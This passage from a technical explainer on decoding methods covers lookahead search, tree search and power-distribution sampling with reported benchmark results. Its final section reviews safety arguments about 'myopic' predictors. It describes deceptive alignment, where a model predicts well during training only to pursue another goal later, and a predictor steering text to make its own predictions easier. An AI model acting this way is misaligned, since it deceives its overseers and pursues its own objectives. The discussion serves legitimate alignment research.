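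Scoring every string of d tokens would be far too slow, but a decoder can skip most of them. Wang, Kuo and Katz (2020), in *Investigating the Decoders of Maximum Likelihood Sequence Models*, use a bound like the one in exact search. Take the weather forecast again, where "rain" has probability 1/2, "sun" 1/4, and "snow" and "fog" 1/8 each. Suppose the likeliest token after "rain" has probability 0.4 and the likeliest after "sun" has 0.9. With a horizon of two tokens, one step goes like this:

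1. Run the network on the prefix and sort the tokens by probability.
2. Run it on the prefix plus "rain". The best pair has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.
3. "Sun" has probability 0.25, which is above 0.2, so run the network on the prefix plus "sun". The best pair has probability 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225.
4. Skip "snow" and "fog". They have probability 0.125 each, so no pair that begins with them can reach 0.225.
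5. Append "sun", forget the second token, and start again from the longer prefix.

Greedy decoding would have chosen "rain" after one run of the network. Lookahead chooses "sun" after three.

### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

This kind of lookahead explores all branches to the same depth, except those it skips. Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go, goes deeper where earlier results were good. *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to text. For each token in the tree, the decoder stores the number of visits N and the average value Q of the texts it has found that continue from that token. Here, a value is an estimate from 0 to 1 of how good the finished text will be.

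Suppose the decoder has already done nine rounds on the forecast example. One more round has four parts.

**Select.** Starting from the prefix, the decoder picks the token with the highest

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where P is the token's probability and c is a constant, here 1. The second part is a bonus for tokens that are probable but that the decoder has seldom tried.

| Token | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
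|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.5 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| sun | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| snow | 0.125 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| fog | 0.125 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The search picks "sun", then keeps applying the same rule to the tokens that follow until it reaches a partial text it has not examined.

**Expand.** It runs the network on that text to get the probabilities of the tokens that could follow.

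**Evaluate.** It gives the new text a value, say 0.8.

**The search passes the value back** along the path, updating each token's N and Q. For "sun", N rises to 3 and Q rises to (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6, so the next round starts with "sun" again. If the value had been 0.2 instead of 0.8, Q would have fallen to 0.4 and the next round would have started with "rain".

After a fixed number of rounds, the decoder appends the token with the most visits or the highest value and starts a new search from there.

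The decoder can store the highest value found among the continuations of each token instead of the average. This is the same choice as between summing over continuations and taking the best one. Leblond and colleagues found that the highest value worked better when the value estimates were good, and the average when they were poor, since a single overestimate affects an average less.

Tree search can be much slower than lookahead. Wang and colleagues tried both on one translation model with a horizon of three tokens. Lookahead took 0.60 seconds per sentence, while Monte Carlo tree search with 20 simulated continuations per token took 32.47 seconds.

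### Depth, breadth and the score at the leaves

All these methods have three settings: how far ahead they look (depth), how many alternatives they keep open (breadth), and how they score the point where a branch stops (the leaf). Depth and breadth determine how thorough the search is, and the leaf score determines its objective.

If the leaf score is the model's log-probability, a search with enough depth and breadth returns the mode. With any other leaf score, an unlimited search returns the highest-scoring text, however improbable. The model's probabilities then affect only which branches the search tries.

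Alternatively, the model can judge its own unfinished work, as GPT-4 does in *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's main test, GPT-4 had to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, given 4, 9, 10 and 13, it could compute 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. At each of the three steps, the program prompted GPT-4 to propose several next equations. It then had GPT-4 judge each proposal three times on whether the remaining numbers could reach 24 ("surely", "maybe" or "impossibly"), and kept the five best candidates.

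The same network produces both the verdict and the next-token probabilities, but they measure different things, since a first equation can be very likely as text and still make 24 unreachable. The verdict can also be wrong. In a crossword test, GPT-4 classified the correct but obsolete word "agend" as a misspelling of "agenda", and this kind of error caused the search to abandon good branches.

The third option is an outside value, such as a rating from a reward model. This replaces the model's probability as the objective altogether.

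### Deeper lookahead in translation

Wang and colleagues used only the model's log-probability and varied the horizon, keeping one text at a time. They tested it on converting images of formulas into LaTeX code, on translating short image captions, and on translating news. These are the BLEU scores:

| Decoder | Formulas | Captions | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 86.24 | 31.67 | 27.50 |
| Horizon 2 | 86.65 | 32.07 | 27.71 |
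| Horizon 3 | 86.71 | 32.20 | 27.62 |
| Horizon 4 | 86.77 | 32.42 | 27.56 |
| Horizon 5 | 86.79 | 32.41 | 27.35 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 86.28 | 33.83 | 28.21 |

On news, where the sentences were more than twice as long as the captions, a horizon of 5 did worse than greedy decoding. Longer horizons made the translations shorter in both tasks. This helped on captions, because greedy translations were too long, but hurt on news, because they were already too short.

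They attribute this to the model giving the end token too much probability. Suppose the end token has probability 0.1 and every token of a proper continuation has 0.6. A decoder with a horizon of 4 continues, because 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13 is greater than 0.1, but with a horizon of 5 it stops, because 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08 is less.

Jinnai and colleagues combined lookahead with beams of 5 to 20 texts and tested it on 100 English–French sentences. Looking further ahead found more probable translations, but BLEU was highest at a depth of 2 and lower at 3. Unlike widening the beam, increasing the depth to 3 hardly affected the length of the translations. At a beam width of 5, a depth of 2 took 54 seconds per sentence, compared with 2 seconds for ordinary beam search. A hundred sentences is a small sample for choosing between depths, but both studies found that the most probable text the search could find was not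 the best translation.

Leblond and colleagues instead changed the leaf score by training networks to predict an unfinished translation's final score. With 50 network runs per token, tree search reached a BLEU score of 39.12 on English–French, no better than the 39.24 from beam search with 4 runs per token. Predicting BLEU requires first predicting the human translation used for scoring, which is as hard as translating.

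With a metric that compares the output directly with the source sentence, tree search scored higher, 86.31 to 84.48. However, human translations scored only 82.83 on this metric, and optimizing it too hard seemed to produce unnatural, word-for-word translations. As with exact search for the mode, a better search can produce worse text when the score is a poor measure of quality.

### Sampling possible futures

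Later methods look ahead by whole reasoning steps and sample a few futures instead of searching them all. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, borrow an idea from engineering called model predictive control: plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first, then plan again. Their decoder works like this:

1. Sample K continuations of several steps each.
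2. Give each one the weight e^(p/τ), where p is its probability under the model and τ is a temperature.
3. Draw one continuation at random in proportion to the weights, and keep only its first step.
4. Repeat from the longer text.

If three continuations have probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 and τ is 0.1, the decoder picks them about 82%, 11% and 7% of the time. With many samples and τ close to zero, it almost always follows the most probable continuation. It then becomes the fixed-horizon decoder, with steps instead of tokens.

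To show that ordinary decoding is myopic, Ma and colleagues compared the probability of Llama 3 8B's step-by-step output with that of the most probable solution that beam search or their own method could find. They called an output myopic if the gap was above 0.01. By this measure, 62.8% of all answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were myopic, as were 76.5% of the wrong answers.

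"Myopic" here describes a search error by the decoder, not what the network computes internally. The threshold is also awkward for long texts. If every solution to a problem has a total probability below 0.01, the gap cannot exceed 0.01, so the output counts as non-myopic however poor the search was.

*Martingale Foresight Sampling* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) scores a step by how much it raises the probability of what comes next. Let F be the probability that the model gives to a simulated future, given everything before it. The value of a step is the average F over several futures sampled after the step, minus F before the step.

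Two candidates that extend the same text have the same F before the step, so the score ranks them only by the probability of their futures. A candidate's own probability affects only how often the decoder samples it. The score therefore keeps the second term in the formula for whole-text probability and drops the first, whereas greedy decoding does the opposite. In the example with A and B, the score would favour B at every horizon, provided the decoder had sampled B. The score steers toward predictable text more strongly than a search for the mode would.

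The name comes from probability theory. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current one, and in a submartingale the expected next value is at least as high. Li and colleagues look for the reasoning path on which F is a submartingale with the steepest rise, and they use related theorems to decide which paths to drop and when to stop looking ahead. As evidence, they report an average change of −0.458 on correct paths and −1.027 on incorrect ones in a logical reasoning test. Correct paths did better, but both averages are negative, so they don't show that quality rises along a correct path.

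### Longer horizon or more computation

Looking ahead takes many extra runs of the network, so better results may come from the extra computation rather than the longer horizon. Researchers can test this by changing only the horizon, or by giving a simpler method the same amount of computation.

The clearest test of the lookahead horizon is in code generation. *AdaDec* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that faulty programs often went wrong at one uncertain token, such as "return" where a loop should have started, and that the model usually ranked the right token second or third. Its decoder is greedy unless the entropy of the next-token distribution passes a threshold learned for each model. It then extends each of the three most likely tokens by five greedy tokens and picks the candidate with the highest average log-probability over all six.

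Without the five extra tokens, this would be greedy decoding, so the whole gain over greedy decoding depends on the lookahead. Averaged over nine models with up to 8 billion parameters, the share of programs that passed their tests rose by this many percentage points:

| Benchmark | Beam search, width 3 | AdaDec |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 3.05 | 3.59 |
| MBPP+ | 4.00 | 7.61 |
| DevEval | 1.45 | 4.53 |

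Beam search did better than AdaDec in 7 of the 27 comparisons and tied in one. AdaDec looked ahead at fewer than 7% of tokens on average. On DevEval it added 7.5 seconds per problem, compared with 24.6 for beam search, so extra computation does not explain AdaDec's lead.

Some of the gain may come from avoiding greedy decoding's usual faults. The biggest improvement was for the smallest Qwen3 model on MBPP+, from 9.5% to 30.4%, and the time per problem fell by a third. He and colleagues attribute such time savings to fewer repetitive loops and less rambling.

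The best lookahead length is also uncertain. On HumanEval+, one small model scored 62.2% with greedy decoding, 65.2% with five tokens of lookahead, and slightly less than that with longer lookahead. The benchmark has 164 problems, so the difference between greedy decoding and the best setting is five problems.

Ma and colleagues also varied the horizon, using Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the computation on GSM8K as a multiple of ordinary decoding.

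| Steps of foresight | GSM8K | HumanEval | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 71.3% | 44.3% | 1 |
| 1 | 77.0% | 45.1% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 76.4% | 48.8% | 7.2 |
| 4 | 77.9% | 52.4% | 14.4 |
| 6 | 78.5% | 57.3% | 21.5 |

On GSM8K, looking one step ahead gives most of the improvement, so sampling several candidates and reweighting them may matter more than looking far ahead. On HumanEval, almost all of the improvement comes from looking further ahead, though computation grows in proportion to the number of steps.

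On GSM8K, the simpler method of voting over eight complete answers got 80.9%, better than six steps of foresight, with about 37% of the computation. On MATH, a set of contest problems, foresight scored 34.0% and voting 31.8%. The two combined reached 40.3%, with 172 times the computation that ordinary decoding uses on GSM8K. A better way of scoring answers can help more than a better search method. With an outside reward model on GSM8K, ranking eight complete answers got 85.9%. Monte Carlo tree search got 85.5% with eight times the computation, and foresight got 89.9% with the same computation as the tree search.

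*Martingale Foresight Sampling* lacks a control of this kind. The method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks from 44.9% to 60.2%, using about 33 times the computation of ordinary decoding. The final answer is a majority vote among the surviving paths, but Li and colleagues do not report what plain voting would achieve with the same amount of computation. When they replaced only the scoring rule with that of an earlier method, φ-Decoding, accuracy fell by just 1.2 points on one benchmark and 1.0 on another. Most of the 15-point gain therefore probably comes from what the two methods share, such as sampling many futures.

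Extra computation does not fully explain the gain from Tree of Thoughts. On 100 fairly hard games of 24, GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out its reasoning once and 9% when it voted over 100 attempts. At least one of the 100 attempts was right in 49% of the games. The tree search solved 74% and generated fewer tokens per game than the 100 attempts did, 5,500 compared with 6,700.

Breadth explains part of this, since the search still solved 45% when it kept one candidate per step instead of five. The rest must come from checking each step before continuing, or from the different prompts that the tree search used. About 60% of the ordinary attempts had already failed after the first equation, and an early check can catch such failures. This fits with *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026), which says that tree search can need fewer samples than picking the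 best of many complete answers if the score for each step is informative.

Yao and colleagues also varied the model that proposed steps and the one that judged them:

| Proposes steps | Judges steps | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |

A better judge helped, but better proposals helped much more, so search cannot make up for good steps that the model never suggests.

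Reasoning models can also write out and compare alternatives in their chain of thought, without a separate search program. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the trees of alternatives that models wrote while playing a game. GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger trees and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium. The paper treats this as causal evidence for search, because the network was the same in both cases. But the higher setting also gave the model more tokens for everything else it wrote, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of search from that of extra computation either.

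Developers can also use search to produce training data. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes how training a network on the good solutions that a search finds can build the search's results into the network's parameters. Greedy decoding from that network would then benefit from lookahead without performing any.

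## Sampling from a sharpened distribution over whole texts

The choice between the next token and the whole text also arises when a decoder samples. Low-temperature sampling sharpens each next-token distribution separately. A decoder could instead sharpen the distribution over whole texts, by raising the probability of every complete text to a power α above 1 and rescaling the results to sum to 1:

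π(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Z, where Z is the sum of P(y′ | x)^α over all texts y′

This is the power distribution. It differs from sampling at temperature 1/α because it rescales probabilities once, over complete texts, while low-temperature sampling rescales them at every token. Without rescaling, the two would match, since a product of powers is the power of the product.

### Powers of sums and sums of powers

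With α = 4, the two-letter example comes out like this:

| Text | Model | Temperature 1/4 | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.40 | 0.165 | 0.606 |
| ba | 0.32 | 0.526 | 0.248 |
| bb | 0.28 | 0.309 | 0.146 |

For the first letter, low-temperature sampling uses only the totals, 0.40 for "a" and 0.60 for "b". It gives "a" a probability of 0.4⁴/(0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴), or about 0.17. The power distribution gives it 0.4⁴/(0.4⁴ + 0.32⁴ + 0.28⁴), or about 0.61. In general, before rescaling, the weight of a token v is:

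low temperature: (Σ P(v z | x))^α

power distribution: Σ P(v z | x)^α

Both sums run over all continuations z. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses these formulas to prove that the two methods differ. As α grows, low-temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding, which returns "ba", while the power distribution concentrates on the most probable text, "ab".

Karan and Du also work out an extreme case in which one token has a total probability of ε, all on a single continuation, and another has a larger total ε′, split equally among N continuations. Low-temperature sampling favours the second token, but the power distribution favours the first whenever ε > ε′/N^(1 − 1/α). They argue that this behaviour suits reasoning, where a few early tokens can commit a model to continuations that are each unlikely and mostly wrong.

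However, probability can also be spread out for harmless reasons, such as an answer having many possible wordings. In the earlier yes-or-no question, sixty wordings of "yes" share a probability of 0.60. The power distribution with α = 4 would return the single wording of "no" more than 99.99% of the time.

The distinction is older than the interest in reasoning. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) calls the usual method "myopic temperature scaling", where "myopic" describes the rescaling step rather than the network's computation. In the paper's example, a model answers "tap cabinet", "tap door" or "close door" with probability 0.3 each. At a temperature of 1/4, "close door" falls to about 6%, only because the other two actions share a first word. Under the power distribution, the three stay equally likely.

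Lowering the temperature at each token can make whole texts more varied. Suppose a first token with probability 0.6 leads to 1,024 equally likely endings, and the only other first token, with probability 0.4, leads to a single ending. The entropy over whole texts is about 7 bits. At a temperature of 1/4, the first token's probability rises to 0.835, and the entropy rises to about 9 bits. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that raising the temperature of a single distribution increases its entropy, but caution that this may fail for language models. Their result does apply to the power distribution, which is a single distribution over whole texts.

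### Sampling by rewriting drafts

Computing Z would mean adding up the powered probabilities of every possible text. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s that needs only the ratio between two probabilities. Their sampler, with α = 4, works like this:

1. Extend the text by 192 tokens, using low-temperature sampling.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything from there on, again at low temperature.
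3. Compute r = (P(new text)/P(old text))^α × Q(old ending)/Q(new ending), where Q is the probability that low-temperature sampling writes that ending.
4. If r is at least 1, keep the new text. Otherwise keep it with probability r, and go back to the old text if it fails.
5. After ten rewrites, return to step 1, until the text ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The second factor in r corrects for endings that low-temperature sampling proposes too often. If the current text is "ba" and the rewrite is "ab", then r = (0.40/0.32)⁴ × 0.526/0.165 ≈ 7.8, so the sampler always accepts the rewrite. It accepts the reverse change 13% of the time. With enough rewrites, the frequency of each text approaches its probability under the power distribution.

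Karan and Du compared this sampler with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, which here rewarded correct answers to contest mathematics problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers on MATH500 (500 such problems), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science):

| Model | Test | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
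| | HumanEval | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Without any training, power sampling came within 4 points of reinforcement learning (GRPO) on mathematics for the two Qwen models and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training had not covered. Its large lead with Phi on HumanEval is less meaningful, because GRPO had lowered that model's score below its untrained 21.3%.

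Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% on MATH500 at temperature 1, and the sampler raised that by 25.2 points. Lowering the temperature, which only sharpens the distribution over each next token, accounts for 19.4 of those points. To gain the other 5.8, the sampler generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary decoding.

Power sampling also kept its answers varied. When Karan and Du drew several answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of them was right, power sampling clearly beat GRPO. Its answers averaged 679 tokens, longer than the 600 for ordinary sampling and about the same as the 671 for GRPO.

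### The lookahead factor

A faster method came in January 2026. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, split the weight that the power distribution gives to a token into two factors:

weight of v = P(v | x)^α × ζ(v), where ζ(v) = Σ P(z | x, v)^α, summed over every continuation z

The first factor is the weight used in low-temperature sampling. The second, ζ, adjusts for the possible continuations. It equals 1 if only one continuation is possible and approaches 0 as the probability spreads over more of them. In the two-letter example, ζ is 1 for "a" and about 0.13 for "b", which raises the probability of "a" from 0.17 to 0.61.

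This correction can be very large. Suppose tokens A and B again have probabilities 0.6 and 0.01, each of the ten steps after A is an even choice between two tokens, and the most likely token at each of the ten steps after B has probability 0.95. At a temperature of 1/4, a decoder picks A about 13 million times as often as B. Under the power distribution with α = 4, it picks B about 11 times as often as A.

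The factor ζ is also a measure of entropy. The Rényi entropy of order α of a distribution p is

H_α = log(Σ p^α) / (1 − α)

For N equally likely outcomes, this is log N, the same as ordinary entropy. Otherwise it depends more on the most likely outcomes than ordinary entropy does. If a token leads half the time to one fixed sentence and otherwise to one of a million equally likely others, the ordinary entropy of what follows is about 11 bits, but the Rényi entropy of order 4 is only 1.3 bits. By definition, log ζ(v) is −(α − 1) times the Rényi entropy of the continuations after v. The power distribution therefore penalizes a token for leading to unpredictable text, much as the search for the mode does.

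Ji and colleagues estimate ζ by sampling. The model generates a continuation z with probability P(z | x, v), so the average of P(z | x, v)^(α − 1) over many samples approaches ζ(v). They do this for eight candidates at a time, with eight continuations each, and correct for the bias from dividing one estimate by another. Their decoder works in blocks of tokens to save time.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the new sampler matched the Metropolis–Hastings sampler on MATH500 (70.8% against 70.6%) and beat it on HumanEval (75.6% against 62.2%). On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the new sampler took 0.22 minutes per problem instead of 2.5. But with that model it scored 75.8%, while a majority vote over 16 ordinary answers scored 78.9%.

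### Do the samplers reach their target?

All these samplers are exact given unlimited computation. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (October 2026), Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argue that with realistic amounts of computation, the samplers don't come close to the power distribution and instead behave like a search that keeps the candidates most probable under the model and drops the rest.

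The problem is clearest in the estimate of ζ. The probabilities of continuations hundreds of tokens long differ by huge factors, and raising them to the power α − 1 makes the differences larger. One sampled continuation then contributes almost the whole average, so the estimate effectively takes a maximum over futures instead of a sum, and the decoder picks the block whose best continuation is most probable.

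Azizi and colleagues proposed a third sampler, Power-SMC, earlier in 2026. It extends many partial texts in parallel, copying those with high weights and discarding those with low ones. Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 texts and α = 4. Within 64 tokens, so few texts held most of the weight that the effective number of texts fell from 64 to about 8. By the end, the texts had only six distinct beginnings. Under a true power distribution, changing α should also change how probable the sampled texts are, but it barely did.

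They ran the Metropolis–Hastings sampler in chains of 400 rewrites. As α grew, the chains increasingly got stuck, accepting almost only more probable texts. They say this happens because the first factor in r outweighs the correction. That explanation doesn't fit Karan and Du's settings, where rewrites come from the model at temperature 1/α. The powers of P then cancel, and r depends only on the Rényi entropies of the next-token distributions along the two endings. A chain could still get stuck, because the entropy differences add up over hundreds of tokens and are multiplied by α − 1.

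Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, give another reason for slow progress. If a model chose its proof method at the tenth token of a thousand, a rewrite from a random position resamples that choice only about 1% of the time. Their version is more likely to cut where the next-token entropy has just jumped. Rewrites from these positions led to more varied final answers than rewrites from positions with little or no jump. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, the change raised accuracy from 67.4% to 71.9%.

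To test whether plain search explains the gains, Talwar and colleagues had each model generate 16 low-temperature answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept and copied the four most probable partial answers. This is close to a beam search over sampled blocks, with no attempt to match the power distribution. On MATH500, it scored within a point of Power-SMC for all three models tested. On GPQA, it scored 1.5 to 3.2 points below Power-SMC, but generating 16 complete answers and picking the one with the highest average log-probability did slightly better than Power-SMC for every model.

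Zhou and colleagues' results look less favourable to simple selection. Their sampler beat choosing the best of many answers by average log-probability in 11 of 12 comparisons with about the same number of sampled tokens. But it also found more probable texts than the original sampler, so its advantage may come only from better search. Neither result shows that the improvement comes from matching the power distribution.

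### Training a model to match the power distribution

Talwar and colleagues tested that directly by training a model to produce the power distribution itself. In the earlier formula for ideal reinforcement learning, a text's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). If the reward is β(α − 1) log P(y | x), the result is P × P^(α − 1) = P^α. Ideal reinforcement learning would therefore produce the power distribution if it rewarded a text only for being probable under the original model.

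During training, they always sample at temperature 1/α. The model thus starts out as an ordinary low-temperature sampler, and the added parameters have to learn only the lookahead factor. Training lowers a cost that adds up over the tokens of each sampled text:

cost at step t = log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − α log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here P is the original model and π is the model being trained, sampled at temperature 1/α. The expected total is lowest when π equals the power distribution.

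An appendix to the paper works out this cost at the very start of training. At that point, π gives each token v the probability P(v)^α / Σ P(u)^α, where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Substituting this into the cost cancels the sampled token's own probability and leaves

cost at step t = −log Σ P(u)^α = (α − 1) × H_α of the next-token distribution at step t

The cost thus depends on how uncertain the original model was at that step, whichever token the decoder drew.

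The training method scores each token by the penalties from its own step onward. The penalty at its own step is the same for every possible token, so tokens differ only in the entropy of the distributions that follow them. Training makes a token more probable if it leads to less uncertainty than the average for that position, and less probable if it leads to more.

This formula favors tokens that lead to predictable text. For α = 4, the ten steps after token A have a Rényi entropy of 1 bit each, so A's future penalty is 3 × 10 = 30 bits, while B's is about 3 bits. The penalty does not measure whether the text is true or the answer is right.

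This calculation uses continuations sampled from the model, whereas the search for the mode looks for the single best one. It is exact only at the start of training, because the cost later depends also on how training has changed π.

The percentages of correct answers on MATH500 were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
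| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best of 16, by average log-probability | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Trained toward the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

Training worked best on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the base model already trained to follow instructions. There it beat low-temperature sampling by 3 points on MATH500 and raised GPQA accuracy from 35.1% to 41.0%. On Phi, it gained 1.9 points on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. These are single training runs, and the 5.9-point gain on GPQA is about 12 of its 198 questions. On MATH500, the gain over picking the best of 16 answers was only 1.4 points.

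With a milder power, α = 1.5, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became more likely to get at least one right answer in many attempts. Talwar and colleagues take this as a sign that mild sharpening brings out reasoning that the model is capable of but rarely samples.

On the base model, the outputs collapsed into very short texts, so there is no accuracy to report. The cost formula suggests that this happens because every further uncertain step adds to the cost, and ending the text stops the increase. Karan and Du's inequality implies the same risk. Suppose an empty answer has probability 1/10,000 and N equally probable good answers share the rest. With α = 4, the power distribution gives the empty answer more probability than all the good ones together once N exceeds about 215,000, which takes only eighteen two-way choices of wording. Exact search for the mode had the same bias toward empty texts.

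Talwar and colleagues conclude that the earlier samplers produced answers of normal length because they did not reach the power distribution. They think instruction-tuned models are less prone to the collapse because they learned during training how long an answer should be.

*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), a separate attempt published the same month, had more success with base models. The model in training writes 16 candidate answers, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them. Training then raises the probability of each answer in proportion to a weight based on the power distribution. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a temperature of 1/4, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 70.1% to 78.5%, and two further training runs reached 79.5% and 81.3%.

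This method has a slightly different target, because it adjusts the weights so that finishing early brings no advantage. It also seems to sharpen less than its nominal α of 4. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues estimated the power actually reflected in the next-token probabilities of a smaller model trained with the same method, and their highest estimate was 2.02.

Its advantage over low temperature is also uneven. Training raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on MATH500 from 65.5% to 78.3% at temperature 1, but lowering the untrained model's temperature to 1/4 gave about 78.5%. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the trained model scored 84.0% and the untrained one 82.0% at its better temperature, a difference smaller than the standard error of about 2.9 points.

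## Whether training makes a predictor myopic

A decoder that maximizes the probability of the whole text steers toward predictable text. Pretraining doesn't build this preference into the network as long as the training text is fixed, even though it also trains the network to give whole texts a high probability. People who call predictors "myopic" often mean that they lack this preference, but they also use the word to claim other things, some of which are false.

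### Three meanings of "myopic"

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, separates three properties. (The byline is janus, though the post says that GPT-4 wrote most of the text from a person's prompts and ideas.)

| Property | Meaning | Does training on existing text favour it? |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic computation | The network computes nothing about later tokens | No |
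| Myopic accuracy | Only the accuracy of the next prediction counts | No, in the usual kind of network |
| Consequence-blindness | Effects on what comes later play no part in the choice of output | Yes, if the text is fixed |

Information about the future often helps predict the next token, so training does not favour myopic computation. For example, working out how the opponent could reply helps predict a strong chess player's move. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the computation before a token can also carry information about later tokens. But training doesn't always teach a network to look ahead. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a known failure in which the network is given part of the correct answer in its prefix and learns to copy the easy tokens that follow. It then gets too little training signal about the early choice that needed planning.

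Myopic accuracy fails for a different reason. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the computation at each position can reuse results from earlier positions. Training therefore adjusts the earlier computation to improve later predictions as well as the next one. According to janus, a model will give up some accuracy on the next token to predict later tokens more accurately.

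This trade differs from steering, though the two are easy to confuse. Preparing for later tokens improves a network's predictions of a text it cannot change, whereas steering would change the text to make it easier to predict.

### The safety argument

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses "myopic" in a sense close to consequence-blindness. A myopic predictor makes each output the best prediction it can, and does not "choose early outputs to make future predictions easier". It may still compute a great deal about the future. The paper contrasts it with an agent that maximizes its long-run accuracy, which might predict poorly now to make later predictions easier. In the extreme, that agent might turn the world into a supercomputer for making predictions. A pure predictor would do this only if it were predicting an agent that would do it.

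The paper proposes getting useful work from a predictor by asking it what would follow a chosen prompt, such as what a researcher would write after a year of work on some problem. This is safe only if the model is predicting. The main worry is deceptive alignment, where a model pursues some other goal and predicts well during training only because that helps it reach the goal later.

The paper argues that training on prediction is less likely to produce a deceptive model than training on other goals. A network that already has a good model of the world needs little more to represent the goal of predicting the next token, whereas "satisfy human preferences" is much harder to specify, so a deceptive model with a simple long-term goal would have less of an advantage in simplicity. Pretraining also does little to reward a network for learning that it is a model in training. Finally, deception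 benefits a model only if it gives weight to the future, which pretraining does not directly encourage.

The paper does not treat this as guaranteed. Predicting people means predicting long-term planners, so the network needs some mechanism for planning, and further training could lead the model to use that mechanism for its own goals. The paper considers this especially likely under reinforcement learning.

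Even a perfectly consequence-blind predictor can write dangerous text. As janus points out, a model that predicts a power-seeking person will produce power-seeking actions, although those actions serve the simulated person's goals rather than the model's.

### Why fixed text does not reward steering

As described earlier, pretraining takes every prefix from the training text, and the loss for a text is the sum of its tokens' negative log-probabilities. (*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) gives the same formula, with the sign reversed, for fine-tuning on responses.)

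Take one prefix c. Let p(v) be how often token v follows c in the training distribution, and q(v) the probability that the network gives it. The average loss at this prefix is

−Σ p(v) log q(v) = entropy of p + Σ p(v) log (p(v)/q(v))

The network's predictions cannot change the entropy of p. The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p. The network therefore does best at this prefix by predicting the true conditional probabilities.

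The average loss for a whole text adds up the losses at all prefixes:

average loss = Σ f(c) × (average loss at c), summed over every prefix c

Here f(c) is the share of training texts that begin with c. It does not depend on q, because the network's predictions do not change the training text. If the network can represent any set of predictions, it can minimize every term at once by predicting the true probabilities everywhere. Distorting one prediction would raise that prediction's term without lowering any other.

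Consider tokens A and B again, with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.01. Suppose a network lowers A to 0.3 and raises B to 0.31 because predictable text follows B. Its average loss at this step rises by

0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.3) − 0.01 × log₂(0.31/0.01) ≈ 0.55 bits

Its later losses stay the same, because A still comes next in 60% of the training texts.

Steering would lower the total loss if the later text followed the network's own choice. Suppose each of the ten steps after A is an even choice between two tokens, which adds 1 bit of expected loss, and each of the ten after B is a 95-to-5 choice, which adds about 0.29 bits. Suppose also that the network draws the first token itself and people write the rest, while training still scores the first prediction against existing text. Moving 0.3 of the probability from A to B would then reduce the expected loss on the later tokens by 0.3 × (10 − 2.9),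 or about 2.1 bits, which is almost four times the loss it adds on the first token.

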